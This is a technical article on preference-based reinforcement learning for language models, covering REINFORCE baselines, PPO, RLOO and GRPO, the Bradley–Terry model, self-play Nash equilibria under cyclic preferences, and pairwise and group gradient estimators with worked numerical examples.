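# Group-relative baselines and variance in preference-based reinforcement learning for language models

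## Policy gradients, baselines and preference comparisons

Developers of language models usually finish a model's training with reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, some procedure grades them, and an update makes the better responses more likely. In preference-based reinforcement learning, the grades come from a judge that reads two responses to the same request and picks the better one. The judge may be a person, a trained preference model, or a language model instructed to compare responses. Group-relative methods sample several responses as a group and raise or lower the probability of each according to how it did against the others.

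The resulting updates are noisy because they rely on a few samples from a very large set of possible texts. Training can remove much of this noise by subtracting a quantity called a baseline from each response's grade, but a poorly chosen baseline also changes what the model learns on average. Both effects follow from a short calculus derivation that predates language models.

### The REINFORCE gradient

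A prompt x is the text a model receives, and a response y is the complete text it generates. The model generates y one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning each possible next token a probability that depends on the prompt and the tokens so far. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in y gives π(y | x), the probability of the whole response. This probability distribution over responses is called a policy, and training adjusts its parameters θ. When the prompt is fixed, we write π(y).

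Suppose for now that every response has a numerical reward r(y). Training should raise the expected reward J = Σ π(y) r(y), where the sum runs over all possible responses. Only π depends on θ, so the gradient of J is Σ ∇π(y) r(y). Nobody can enumerate that sum, but the chain rule gives ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇log π(y), which turns it into an average over the model's own responses:

∇J = Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) r(y) = E[s(y) r(y)], with s(y) = ∇log π(y).

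The vector s(y), called the score function, points in the direction in parameter space that raises the log-probability of y fastest. Multiplying the score of a sampled response by its reward gives an estimate of ∇J. In *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, Williams (1992) named this family of methods REINFORCE, an acronym for "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility". The factor is the learning rate, the offset reinforcement is the reward minus a baseline, and the eligibility is the score function.

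Many implementations treat each token as a separate action. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) argues for treating the entire response as one action, because the reward arrives only when the response is complete.

### Why a baseline is free, and when it is not

The score function averages to zero under the policy, because probabilities always add up to one:

E[s(y)] = Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) = ∇1 = 0.

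If we replace r(y) with r(y) − b, the expected update becomes ∇J − E[b s(y)]. When b is independent of y, E[b s(y)] = E[b] · E[s(y)] = E[b] · 0 = 0, so the baseline leaves the expected update unchanged. The proof uses independence only to split the expectation of the product into a product of expectations. So b may be random, and it may depend on the prompt or on other responses to that prompt, as long as it carries no information about y. *LE CRITIQUE* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) points out that independence is sufficient but not necessary; the proof requires only that E[b s(y)] = 0.

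A toy case shows how much a baseline can reduce variance. Suppose a model has two possible responses, A with probability 1/4 and B with probability 3/4, and a single parameter, the log-odds of A. Then s(A) = 3/4 and s(B) = −1/4. If the rewards are 11 for A and 10 for B, the true gradient is (1/4)(3/4)(11) − (3/4)(1/4)(10) = 0.1875, which slightly favours A. Without a baseline, a single sample gives either 8.25 or −2.5. The update goes the wrong way with probability 3/4, and the variance is about 21.7. Subtracting the mean reward, 10.25, changes the two possible estimates to 0.5625 and 0.0625. Their expected value is still 0.1875, but the variance falls to about 0.047.

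The best constant here is b = 10.75 rather than the mean reward, since both samples then give exactly 0.1875 and the variance vanishes. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, restate the general rule that the variance-minimising constant is E[r(y) ‖s(y)‖²] / E[‖s(y)‖²], an average of rewards that gives more weight to responses with large scores. They add that longer responses have larger scores and that length tends to correlate with reward, so the plain mean may be far from optimal for language models. Practitioners mostly use the mean anyway, which can be computed from the rewards alone.

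### From PPO's critic to group baselines

A running average of past rewards, which Williams discusses, would satisfy the independence condition. It is a crude baseline when prompts differ in difficulty, since a mediocre answer to an easy prompt can still score above the average. For years the standard remedy was a learned critic, as in proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017).

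The critic is a second network, typically a copy of the language model that outputs a single number. It predicts the final reward from the prompt and the tokens so far. These predictions give PPO a baseline suited to the prompt and also assign credit within a response, since a token that raises the prediction receives a positive advantage (the weight that multiplies its score). A setting λ between 0 and 1 controls how much PPO relies on the predictions. At λ = 1, the advantage is the actual reward minus the prediction, and an inaccurate critic adds noise without bias. At lower values, the predictions partly replace the reward, so the critic's errors bias the gradient.

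PPO has another component, clipping, which deals with reused data. Sampling is expensive, so PPO takes several gradient steps on one batch of responses, and after the first step the current policy π is no longer the policy π_old that wrote them. Let ρ be the ratio of a token's probability under π to its probability under π_old, and A its advantage. PPO maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A),

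where clip holds ρ inside the stated interval. Once ρ has left the interval in the direction the advantage favours, the token stops contributing to the gradient. On seven simulated robotics tasks Schulman and colleagues measured an average normalised score of 0.82 with ε = 0.2, against −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty. Clipping seems to matter much less for language models that start from a good pretrained policy. Ahmadian and colleagues found that it was active less than 5% of the time, and that removing it made no meaningful difference. Lambert, in *Lecture 4*, of his course on post-training, notes that with one gradient step per batch ρ is always 1 and clipping never activates. The PPO update is then just the score times the advantage, and the algebra of baselines applies as it stands.

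PPO's critic takes up memory and can be hard to train. Lambert counts four models in memory for PPO: the policy, the critic, a frozen reference model and a reward model. At 7 billion parameters, each takes about 14 gigabytes, not counting the working memory needed for training. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) adds that when only the last token receives a reward, it is hard to train a critic that is accurate at every token.

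Groups offer a cheaper baseline. Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019), in *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!*, trained a model to plan short tours through a set of points. They drew several samples for each problem and let the other samples supply the baseline. For a group of G independent responses y₁, …, y_G to one prompt, with rewards r₁, …, r_G, the leave-one-out baseline for response i is

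bᵢ = (1/(G − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} rⱼ.

REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) averages (rᵢ − bᵢ) s(yᵢ) over the group. Since bᵢ depends only on the rewards of the other responses, it is independent of yᵢ, so the estimate is unbiased.

*DeepSeekMath* introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which uses the group-mean baseline r̄ = (1/G) Σⱼ rⱼ, this time including the response under evaluation. In its original form GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

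Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / std(r₁, …, r_G).

GRPO assigns the same advantage Aᵢ to every token of response i and keeps PPO's clipping. The *DeepSeekMath* run sampled 64 responses per prompt. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) introduced a variant, Dr. GRPO, which still subtracts the group's mean reward but no longer divides by its standard deviation.

These methods give up the critic's token-by-token credit. Ahmadian and colleagues' results suggest that this loss matters little. In their PPO runs, the reward fell steadily as they lowered λ, which makes training rely more on the critic, and RLOO beat PPO on every dataset and model they tried. However, when Venkatraman and colleagues gave the critic information that the policy never sees, such as the correct answer or the other responses in the group, it beat the group mean in all three of their comparisons with a 4-billion-parameter model.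 They had only two or three runs per setting, so this result is only suggestive.

### The factor (G − 1)/G

The group mean breaks the independence condition, because r̄ contains rᵢ. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, compares it to grading a student on a curve that includes the student's own score. For scalar rewards the damage is slight, and it can be computed exactly. The other rewards sum to G r̄ − rᵢ, so

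rᵢ − bᵢ = rᵢ − (G r̄ − rᵢ)/(G − 1) = (G/(G − 1)) (rᵢ − r̄),

and therefore rᵢ − r̄ = ((G − 1)/G)(rᵢ − bᵢ). Take four responses with rewards 3, 1, 0 and 0. The group mean is 1 and the group-mean advantages are 2, 0, −1 and −1. The leave-one-out baselines are 1/3, 1, 4/3 and 4/3, which give advantages of 8/3, 0, −4/3 and −4/3. Each group-mean advantage is 3/4 of its leave-one-out counterpart.

The proof of the baseline theorem leads to the same result. The mean r̄ contains rᵢ with weight 1/G, and the other rewards are independent of yᵢ, so E[r̄ s(yᵢ)] = ∇J/G. The expected update is therefore ∇J − ∇J/G, which has the same direction as ∇J and (G − 1)/G of its length. It is half as long as ∇J for pairs and about 1.6% shorter for groups of 64. A larger learning rate corrects for this, provided every prompt has the same group size.

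*What Broke & Why* says to expect an RLOO run to be "slightly cleaner, not different in kind". Even that overstates the effect of the choice of mean, because the two baselines give the same update up to a constant factor. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) attributes the real difference between original GRPO and RLOO to GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which rescales updates by different amounts for different prompts.

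The unbiasedness argument assumes that rᵢ depends on yᵢ and on no other response in the group. If the reward is instead the share of comparisons that yᵢ won against its own group, each reward depends on several responses. The algebraic identity still holds, since it holds for any G numbers, but the independence step has to be checked again.

### Preferences and the Bradley–Terry model

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko et al., 2023) describes a judge by a preference function P(y ≻ y'), the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers response y to response y' for a given prompt. The same notation can be used for any judge. A probability is appropriate because people disagree. The labelers who produced the training data for OpenAI's InstructGPT, for example, agreed with one another about 73% of the time (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*,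 2022).

A preference function is antisymmetric if P(y ≻ y') + P(y' ≻ y) = 1 for every pair of responses y and y'. Any response then has a probability of 1/2 of being preferred to a copy of itself. A judge that favours whichever response comes first violates this condition.

The Bradley–Terry model assumes much more. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets it out, each response has a scalar reward, and only the difference between two rewards matters:

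P(y ≻ y') = σ(r(y) − r(y')), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

In the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap between two responses is the log-odds that the higher-reward one wins. A gap of 1 means a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 2 means 88%. These gaps add, so if A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A must beat C 88% of the time. The model therefore cannot represent circular preferences, which *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists among the ways human judgements violate it.

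Adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt does not change any Bradley–Terry probability, so comparisons determine only the differences between those rewards, not their absolute level. Subtracting a group baseline removes that level, and *DeepSeekMath* cites this fit with comparison-trained reward models as an argument for group-relative advantages.

### Standard RLHF and the KL penalty

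Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses comparisons only once, to build a reward. In the InstructGPT work, labelers ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. The researchers fitted a reward model by minimising the average of −log σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)), where y_w is the preferred response in a pair and y_l the other, which is maximum likelihood estimation under the Bradley–Terry model. They then ran PPO to maximise the fitted reward. Because the policy is trained only on this scalar reward, any information in the comparisons that a scalar cannot express is lost before reinforcement learning begins. The alternative is to have the judge compare fresh samples from the current policy and to use the outcomes directly.

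Either way, developers usually add a penalty for drifting from a reference model π_ref, typically the model before reinforcement learning. The objective becomes E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref), where the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the policy's own responses, and β sets the penalty's strength. At β = 0.04, the value in the *DeepSeekMath* run, the penalty subtracts about 0.09 from the reward for a response that is ten times as probable under the policy as under the reference. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) explains that one purpose of the penalty is to keep the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model was trained. Ahmadian and colleagues note that without it the model's writing loses coherence.

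REINFORCE can handle the penalty by including it in the reward, which becomes R(y) = r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). This reward depends on θ, so differentiating the objective produces an extra term, E[∇R(y)] = −β E[s(y)], which is zero because the score s(y) has mean zero. The gradient therefore keeps the form E[s(y) R(y)]. PPO implementations for language models usually include the penalty in the reward this way, token by token. GRPO computes its advantages from the raw rewards and adds the penalty to the loss as a separate term, so the group mean and standard deviation exclude it.

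## The objective: beating samples from the current policy

A reward model can grade a response in isolation, but a comparison needs a second response, so the designer of a preference-based method has to choose an opponent. For two policies π and π', Munos and colleagues define the expected preference

P(π ≻ π') = E[P(y ≻ y')], with y drawn from π and y' drawn independently from π'.

Similarly, P(y ≻ π') is the probability that a particular response y beats a random response from π'. Antisymmetry also holds for policies, so P(π ≻ π') + P(π' ≻ π) = 1. The formulas below are for a single prompt, and training averages them over many prompts.

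### A fixed opponent

The simplest opponent is a policy µ that never changes, such as the model that wrote the responses in an existing dataset of comparisons. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, proposed maximising

P(π ≻ µ) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

They named the method identity preference optimisation (IPO). Because µ is fixed, P(y ≻ µ) depends only on y, and the problem is ordinary KL-penalised reinforcement learning with a reward between 0 and 1. It has an exact solution. Let

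π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(P(y ≻ µ)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this into the objective turns it into β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence is zero only when π = π*, so π* is the unique best policy.

The "identity" in IPO refers to the function Ψ in a more general objective, which maximises the average of Ψ(P(y ≻ y')) for some increasing Ψ. IPO uses the identity function, Ψ(q) = q, so it maximises the average probability itself. If Ψ is instead the log-odds, log(q/(1 − q)), and the Bradley–Terry model holds, the result is standard RLHF, because the log-odds of winning is then the reward gap.

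The two choices differ most when one response always wins. Its log-odds of winning are infinite, so the best policy under the log-odds objective never produces the loser, however large β is. Under IPO, with two responses and uniform µ and π_ref, the winner has P(y ≻ µ) = 3/4 and the loser 1/4. The best policy then produces the winner with probability σ(1/(2β)), which is 62% at β = 1 and 99% at β = 0.1, so the penalty still limits how far the policy moves from π_ref. This matters with small datasets, because a response that truly wins 80% of the time will win all three of three comparisons about half the time, and a fit to the raw log-odds would then treat it as infinitely better. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that standard RLHF avoids this problem in practice because its reward models underfit.

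IPO also needs no new samples. For each recorded pair, with winner y_w and loser y_l, it minimises

(h − 1/(2β))², where h = log[π(y_w)/π(y_l)] − log[π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l)].

The drawback is that µ stays fixed while the policy improves. In a summarisation experiment, Munos and colleagues trained one policy against the fixed initial model and another against itself. PaLM 2, a large language model, preferred the self-trained policy's summaries 79% of the time. The size of the gap may partly reflect the choice of settings, since they had not tuned each method separately. A plausible explanation for the advantage is that almost any decent summary beats a weak opponent, so the win probabilities bunch up near 1 and give little information about which summaries are best.

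### The policy as its own opponent

The natural fix is to replace µ with the current policy π, but doing so literally leaves nothing to optimise. By antisymmetry, P(π ≻ π) = 1 − P(π ≻ π), so P(π ≻ π) = 1/2 for every policy and its derivative is zero.

The product rule shows where the learning signal goes. Differentiating P(π ≻ π) gives two terms, one for each role the policy plays:

E[s(y) P(y ≻ y')] + E[s(y') P(y ≻ y')].

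The second term equals the first with a minus sign, because P(y ≻ y') can be written as 1 − P(y' ≻ y) and the constant 1 contributes nothing when scores average to zero. In the earlier toy case, the policy writes A with probability 1/4 and B with probability 3/4. If A beats B 80% of the time, the first term is 0.056 in favour of A. The second is −0.056, since making the opponent more likely to write A lowers the first player's win rate by the same amount.

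Training therefore keeps the first term and drops the second. In code this takes a stop-gradient, an operation that passes a value through unchanged but sets its derivative to zero. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, apply it to the opponent's distribution. The opponent's responses come from the current policy, but the update treats that distribution as fixed. The result is the self-play gradient,

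g = E[s(y) P(y ≻ y')] = E[s(y) K(y, y')], with y and y' both drawn from π.

The second form uses the centred preference K = P − 1/2, and the two forms agree because 1/2 is a constant baseline. At each step, g is the REINFORCE gradient for the reward P(y ≻ π). That reward changes at the next step because π has changed.

As a result, the training reward cannot be used to measure progress. If the judge compares every pair in a group, each comparison contributes one win in total, so the average win rate is exactly 1/2 in every group, whether the policy is improving, stuck or getting worse.

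Measuring progress requires a fixed opponent. Calandriello and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 2,000 steps and compared each one, on 2,000 validation prompts, with a fixed policy they had trained by standard reinforcement learning. The opponent should also be reasonably strong, because win rates against a weak one can be misleading. In the experiment by Munos and colleagues, a policy trained against a mixture of itself and the starting model beat the RLHF policy about 60% of the time, even though the RLHF policy had the higher win rate against the starting model (99.0% versus 98.2%).

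### The fixed point and the game behind it

With the KL penalty included, the expected update is

E[s(y) (P(y ≻ π) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)))].

Suppose the policy has a separate adjustable parameter for every response. The update then vanishes only if the bracket has the same value for all responses, because otherwise the update would shift probability towards the responses with above-average values. Setting the bracket to a constant and solving for π(y) gives

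π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(P(y ≻ π)/β).

This is the IPO solution with µ replaced by π. Since π appears on both sides, the equation is a condition that the policy must satisfy rather than a formula for computing π.

The condition describes a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. In the regularised preference game, one player picks π, the other picks π', and the first receives

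P(π ≻ π') − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) + β KL(π' ‖ π_ref).

The second player receives one minus this amount. The last term does not depend on the first player's policy and is included so that the two payoffs sum to 1. The best reply to an opponent who plays π is the IPO solution with µ = π. At the fixed point, this best reply is π itself for both players, so neither gains by switching.

Munos and colleagues proved that this game has exactly one equilibrium for any β > 0. If π₁ and π₂ were both equilibrium policies, each would secure at least 1/2 against the other, and since the payoffs sum to 1, each would get exactly 1/2. But π₂ also gets 1/2 against itself, so π₁ and π₂ would both be best replies to π₂. The best reply is unique, so π₁ and π₂ must be the same policy.

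The equilibrium comes with a guarantee. Writing π* now for the equilibrium policy, any rival π' satisfies

P(π' ≻ π*) ≤ 1/2 + β [KL(π' ‖ π_ref) − KL(π* ‖ π_ref)].

A rival can therefore beat π* more than half the time only by moving further from the reference model than π* does. Without the penalty, no policy can beat π* more than half the time, which makes π* a von Neumann winner. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) calls such a policy a minimax winner and notes that the minimax theorem guarantees one exists. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (Cai and Zheng, 2026) traces the idea to social choice theory and the "maximal lotteries" of Kreweras (1965) and Fishburn (1984), which select among candidates at random with carefully chosen probabilities.

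*AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) argues that, on this view, an aligned policy is one that no competitor dominates, and that it need not maximise a hidden utility. These results assume a free parameter for every response. Responses in a real language model share parameters, so the gradient can vanish at policies that are not equilibria.

### A three-response cycle

Suppose response A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.8. The last two columns show how often each response beats a random sample from each of two policies.

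| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against π = (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | Against uniform π |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.50 |

The entry for C against the first policy, for example, is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.62. C does well because the policy writes A most of the time and C beats A. The self-play gradient therefore raises the probability of C and lowers that of B. B's win rate rises as C becomes more common, because B beats C. At the uniform policy, all three win half the time and the gradient is zero.

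If the reference model is uniform too, the uniform policy satisfies the fixed-point condition for every β. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) proves this for cycles of any strength, but also finds that iterated updates can circle the fixed point without reaching it. A non-uniform reference model pulls the fixed point towards itself. With π_ref = (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and β = 0.3, the fixed point is roughly (0.54, 0.16, 0.30). C still wins 61% of its comparisons there, and only the KL penalty stops its probability from rising further.

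No scalar reward can reproduce these preferences, since it would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A). A reward model trained on the comparisons will still assign rewards, but they depend on which policy wrote the responses. Munos and colleagues proved that the best-fitting Bradley–Terry reward reproduces each response's average win rate against the policy that supplied the data. If that policy writes A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, their average win rates are 0.50, 0.38 and 0.62, and matching them requires rewards of about 0, −0.5 and 0.5. This model predicts that C beats B 73% of the time, but B actually beats C 80% of the time. Maximising the reward without a penalty gives a policy that always writes C and loses four times out of five to one that always writes B.

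The first self-play step from the same policy also favours C. The two methods diverge afterwards because the self-play reward changes with the policy, while the fitted reward stays fixed. Refitting the reward model on fresh samples would narrow the difference. For example, a reward model refitted on samples from the uniform policy would give all three responses the same reward.

### What changes when a reward does exist

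If the Bradley–Terry model holds, P(y ≻ π) is an average of σ(r(y) − r(y')) over the opponent's responses. This average rises with r(y) for any opponent, so preference and reward rank responses in the same order. Chen and colleagues show that IPO with a uniform reference model also ranks responses correctly under a weaker condition, strong transitivity, which requires that when A ranks above B and B above C, A beats C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. Swamy and colleagues note that without a KL penalty the two objectives also share an optimal policy.

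Win probabilities do not preserve the margins between rewards. Take three responses with rewards 0, 2 and 6. Against an opponent that always writes the first, the second wins 88% of the time and the third 99.8%. The reward gap between the second and third is twice the gap between the first and second (4 versus 2), but the gap in win probability is much smaller (0.12 versus 0.38). The preference objective therefore has much less to gain from turning a good response into an excellent one.

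How much the margins saturate depends on the opponent, which self-play makes stronger. Against responses with reward 4, the same two responses win 12% and 88% of the time, a gap of 0.76. Distinctions among the best responses matter more once the policy regularly writes good responses. Chen and colleagues prove a version of this for IPO. If the responses' preference profiles meet a certain dominance condition, shifting the opponent's samples towards higher-ranked responses widens the log-probability gaps that IPO learns between them. They see this as a benefit but also a risk, because it makes the policy less diverse.

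Constraints on the policy can make the two objectives disagree even when Bradley–Terry holds exactly. Munos and colleagues give an example with three responses whose rewards are 0, log 9 ≈ 2.20 and log 2 ≈ 0.69, where the policy must write the first exactly twice as often as the second. Writing only the first two in that ratio earns an average reward of 0.73, compared with 0.69 for always writing the third. Yet the third response beats that mixture with probability 50/99 ≈ 0.505, because the occasional high-reward response raises the mixture's average reward more than its win rate.

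### The case for the objective

The main argument is that a judge's preferences may not fit any reward function, even if every individual is consistent. Munos and colleagues give an example with three people, who rank three options from best to worst as C, A, B; B, C, A; and A, B, C. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Pooling ratings from many people can create such a cycle even if no rater makes a mistake.

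It is less clear how often this happens. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) shows that a reward can reproduce the majority preferences if and only if they contain no cycle. It also proves that when at least three labelers draw their rankings at random, with some rankings more likely than others, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. But this result assumes random rankings, and a single cycle among many responses may not matter much.

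The data from Chen and colleagues suggest the opposite. They built preference matrices for sets of four responses from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings, and kept 118 with cycles and 4,924 that were strongly transitive. Their procedure made cycles more likely, since it picked a quality such as helpfulness at random for each pair. Four responses is a small set, but these numbers make it hard to believe that cycles are the norm.

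Some cycles are just errors by the judge. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that GPT-4-Turbo gave non-transitive judgements in all four test scenarios, generally more so when the compared models were close in quality, and that GPT-3.5-Turbo was worse. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) finds less intransitivity in GPT-4o than in the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Mixing three responses of nearly equal quality arguably does little harm, even if the cycle among them is spurious. This defence works for GPT-4-Turbo but less well for GPT-3.5-Turbo, whose intransitivity stayed high even when the quality gaps were larger.

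A second argument concerns mixed solutions, which spread probability over several responses. Munos and colleagues describe three groups of people whose combined preferences form a cycle. When the groups make up 31%, 34.5% and 34.5% of the population, the von Neumann winner produces the three responses with probabilities 34.5%, 34.5% and 31%. A reward model scores one response slightly higher, and a policy that maximises this reward without a KL penalty produces that response every time. A small shift in the population would make the policy always produce a different response. Swamy and colleagues add that noise in the reward model's training data may break such ties in practice. With a KL penalty the contrast is weaker, because a tiny reward gap shifts the policy only moderately.

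### Objections and replies

The preference objective measures how often an answer wins, but not by how much. If 60% of users slightly prefer one answer and 40% find it harmful, the win rate is still 60%. This loses useful information when trustworthy scores exist. When the data consist only of comparisons, though, the magnitudes in a Bradley–Terry reward are unreliable too, because they come from how often people disagree. A trivial improvement that everyone notices wins every time and gets an infinite reward gap, while an important improvement that divides opinion gets a small one.

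Cai and Zheng object that the equilibrium can exclude minority preferences. If 51% of users prefer A and 49% prefer B, the von Neumann winner always produces A. Offering users several samples does not help, because the samples are all the same. They prove that a policy trained for users who choose among k samples can guarantee a win rate of k/(k + 1), while the von Neumann winner has no general guarantee meaningfully above 1/2.

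Liu and colleagues are more optimistic about diversity. They prove that the unregularised equilibrium is mixed exactly when no single response beats all the others by majority. They also prove that such a majority favourite becomes rare under their random-ranking model as the number of responses grows. With three labelers, its probability falls roughly as one over the square root of that number. Which view is right therefore depends on how often a majority favourite exists. The HelpSteer matrices suggest that one often does, which favours Cai and Zheng.

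In the objective's defence, no system that returns a single answer can guarantee a win rate above 1/2 against every rival, since a rival can always copy the policy. The KL penalty also keeps some probability on the response the minority prefers. With β = 0.04 and a reference model that writes A and B equally often, a 51–49 preference for A raises its probability only to about 56%.

The last objection is that a response's grade depends on what else the policy writes. Suppose A beats both B and C 60% of the time, which makes it the majority favourite, and B always beats C. If the policy writes C 80% of the time and A and B 10% each, A's win rate is 0.59 and B's is 0.89, so training at first favours B, the wrong response. Against a fixed opponent this error is permanent, and Chen and colleagues prove that no fixed sampling distribution avoids it for all preferences. Self-play can correct it,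 because A's win rate overtakes B's once C has become rare enough.

Self-play cannot correct for responses that never appear, and a response with probability 1 in 10,000 turns up only about once in 156 groups of 64. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) cites a result by Xie and colleagues (2025) on a related method. If the reference model rarely writes good responses, the difficulty of learning only from the policy's own samples can depend exponentially on the strength of the KL regularisation. *Efficient Exploration* proposes adding responses from opponents trained to expose poorly covered parts of the game. Reward-based reinforcement learning has the same limitation if it samples only from its own policy, so this is a reason to explore more rather than to go back to scalar rewards.

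## Turning comparisons into a gradient estimate

The self-play gradient g averages over every pair of responses the policy could write, so training has to estimate it from a few samples per prompt. The basic estimators below differ in how many of the sampled responses they update, but all have g as their expected value. Several published algorithms, including some that look like ordinary regression, use one of these estimators.

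### From one comparison to a group

The simplest estimator needs two samples and one comparison. Draw y and y' independently from the policy, ask the judge for P(y ≻ y'), and compute

s(y) (P(y ≻ y') − 1/2) = s(y) K(y, y').

The estimate's expected value is g by definition. If the judge only picks a winner, we replace P(y ≻ y') with 1 if y wins and 0 if it loses, which adds noise but doesn't change the mean.

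This one-sided estimator updates y and uses y' only as an opponent, so y' can come from any policy. The Nash-MD algorithm of Munos and colleagues relies on this to draw y' from a mixture of the current policy and the reference model.

When y' comes from the current policy too, it seems wasteful not to learn from it. Swapping the roles gives a second estimate from the same comparison, s(y') K(y', y), which equals −s(y') K(y, y'). The average of the two is the pairwise estimator,

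½ (s(y) − s(y')) K(y, y').

The update raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other. Both estimates have mean g, so their average does too.

In the earlier toy case, where A has probability 1/4 and beats B 80% of the time, the one-sided estimate is 0.225 if y is A and y' is B, and 0.075 if y is B and y' is A. The pairwise estimate is 0.15 in both cases. Both estimates are zero when the two samples are the same. Both have a mean of 0.056, but the pairwise estimate has a variance of 0.0053, compared with 0.0074 for the one-sided estimate.

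Calandriello and colleagues prove that the pairwise estimator has the lower variance under a condition on the scores and preferences. Their condition guarantees a reduction of at least half. Even without it, the variance cannot rise, because the pairwise estimator averages two estimates that have the same variance. In the toy case, which violates the condition, the variance still falls.

With G responses, the judge can compare every pair. Let wᵢ be the win rate of response i, its average preference over the other G − 1 responses. The group estimator is

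(1/G) Σᵢ s(yᵢ) (wᵢ − 1/2).

Writing out the win rates turns this into a sum of s(yᵢ) K(yᵢ, yⱼ) over all ordered pairs, divided by G(G − 1). Each unordered pair appears once in each order, and the two terms sum to (s(yᵢ) − s(yⱼ)) K(yᵢ, yⱼ). There are G(G − 1)/2 unordered pairs, so the group estimator is the average of the pairwise estimator over all of them. When G = 2, there is only one pair, so the two estimators are the same.

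Suppose the first of three responses beats the second with probability 0.8 and the third with probability 0.6, and the second beats the third with probability 0.7. The win rates are 0.70, 0.45 and 0.35. Subtracting 0.5 from each and dividing by the three responses gives the scores s₁, s₂ and s₃ weights of 0.20/3, −0.05/3 and −0.15/3. The pairwise method adds 0.15(s₁ − s₂), 0.05(s₁ − s₃) and 0.10(s₂ − s₃) to get 0.20s₁ − 0.05s₂ − 0.15s₃. Dividing by the three pairs gives the same answer.

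An average of this kind, which applies one function to all pairs of independent samples, is called a U-statistic. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) proved the corresponding identity for scalar rewards in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*: the leave-one-out gradient is the average over pairs of ½(s(yᵢ) − s(yⱼ))(rᵢ − rⱼ). The preference version replaces the reward gap rᵢ − rⱼ with K(yᵢ, yⱼ). Reward gaps around any three responses must sum to zero, but centred preferences need not, so the same formula also covers cyclic preferences. The identity also makes it possible to use standard results on the estimator's mean squared error.

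### SPO: win rates as rewards

Swamy and colleagues developed SPO (self-play preference optimization), an algorithm that uses win rates as rewards. They tested it on simulated control tasks, where the judge compares trajectories, the full records of single attempts at a task. The reward for a new trajectory is its average result against a queue of 10 to 100 of the agent's recent trajectories, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. SPO then spreads this reward evenly over the trajectory's time steps and passes it to a standard reinforcement learning algorithm such as PPO.

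The queue reduces the number of new trajectories the method needs, because old ones remain usable as opponents for a while. This does not work for language models, because answers to different prompts cannot be meaningfully compared. A language-model version has to sample and compare several responses to each prompt, as the group estimator does.

The experiments tested SPO against a reward model that the researchers kept refitting to fresh comparisons. This is a stronger baseline than the fixed reward model of standard RLHF. When Swamy and colleagues froze the reward model partway through training, its results consistently got worse. The SPO agent and the baseline agent differed only in the source of their reward, so the tests isolate its effect.

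SPO did best where no single reward could explain the preferences. It found the von Neumann winner almost exactly in a task with three options and three populations whose combined preferences formed a cycle, across a range of population sizes. The agent with the reward model always settled on one option. In a second cyclic task, a simulated four-legged robot walked on a plane divided into slices of a circle. The judge preferred trajectories that ended in the next slice or, within a slice, further from the centre. The von Neumann winner spreads its endpoints evenly around the circle. SPO's robot matched this only on average, as its endpoints moved round the circle during training.

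In another task, the judge favored higher total reward but capped what the agent could earn in the last quarter of an attempt. An agent that stays under the cap in every quarter can earn at most four times the cap in total. SPO consistently exceeded that total by collecting more early on, while the reward-model agent often struggled to. The reward model scored individual moments, so it could not easily represent a rule about only the final quarter.

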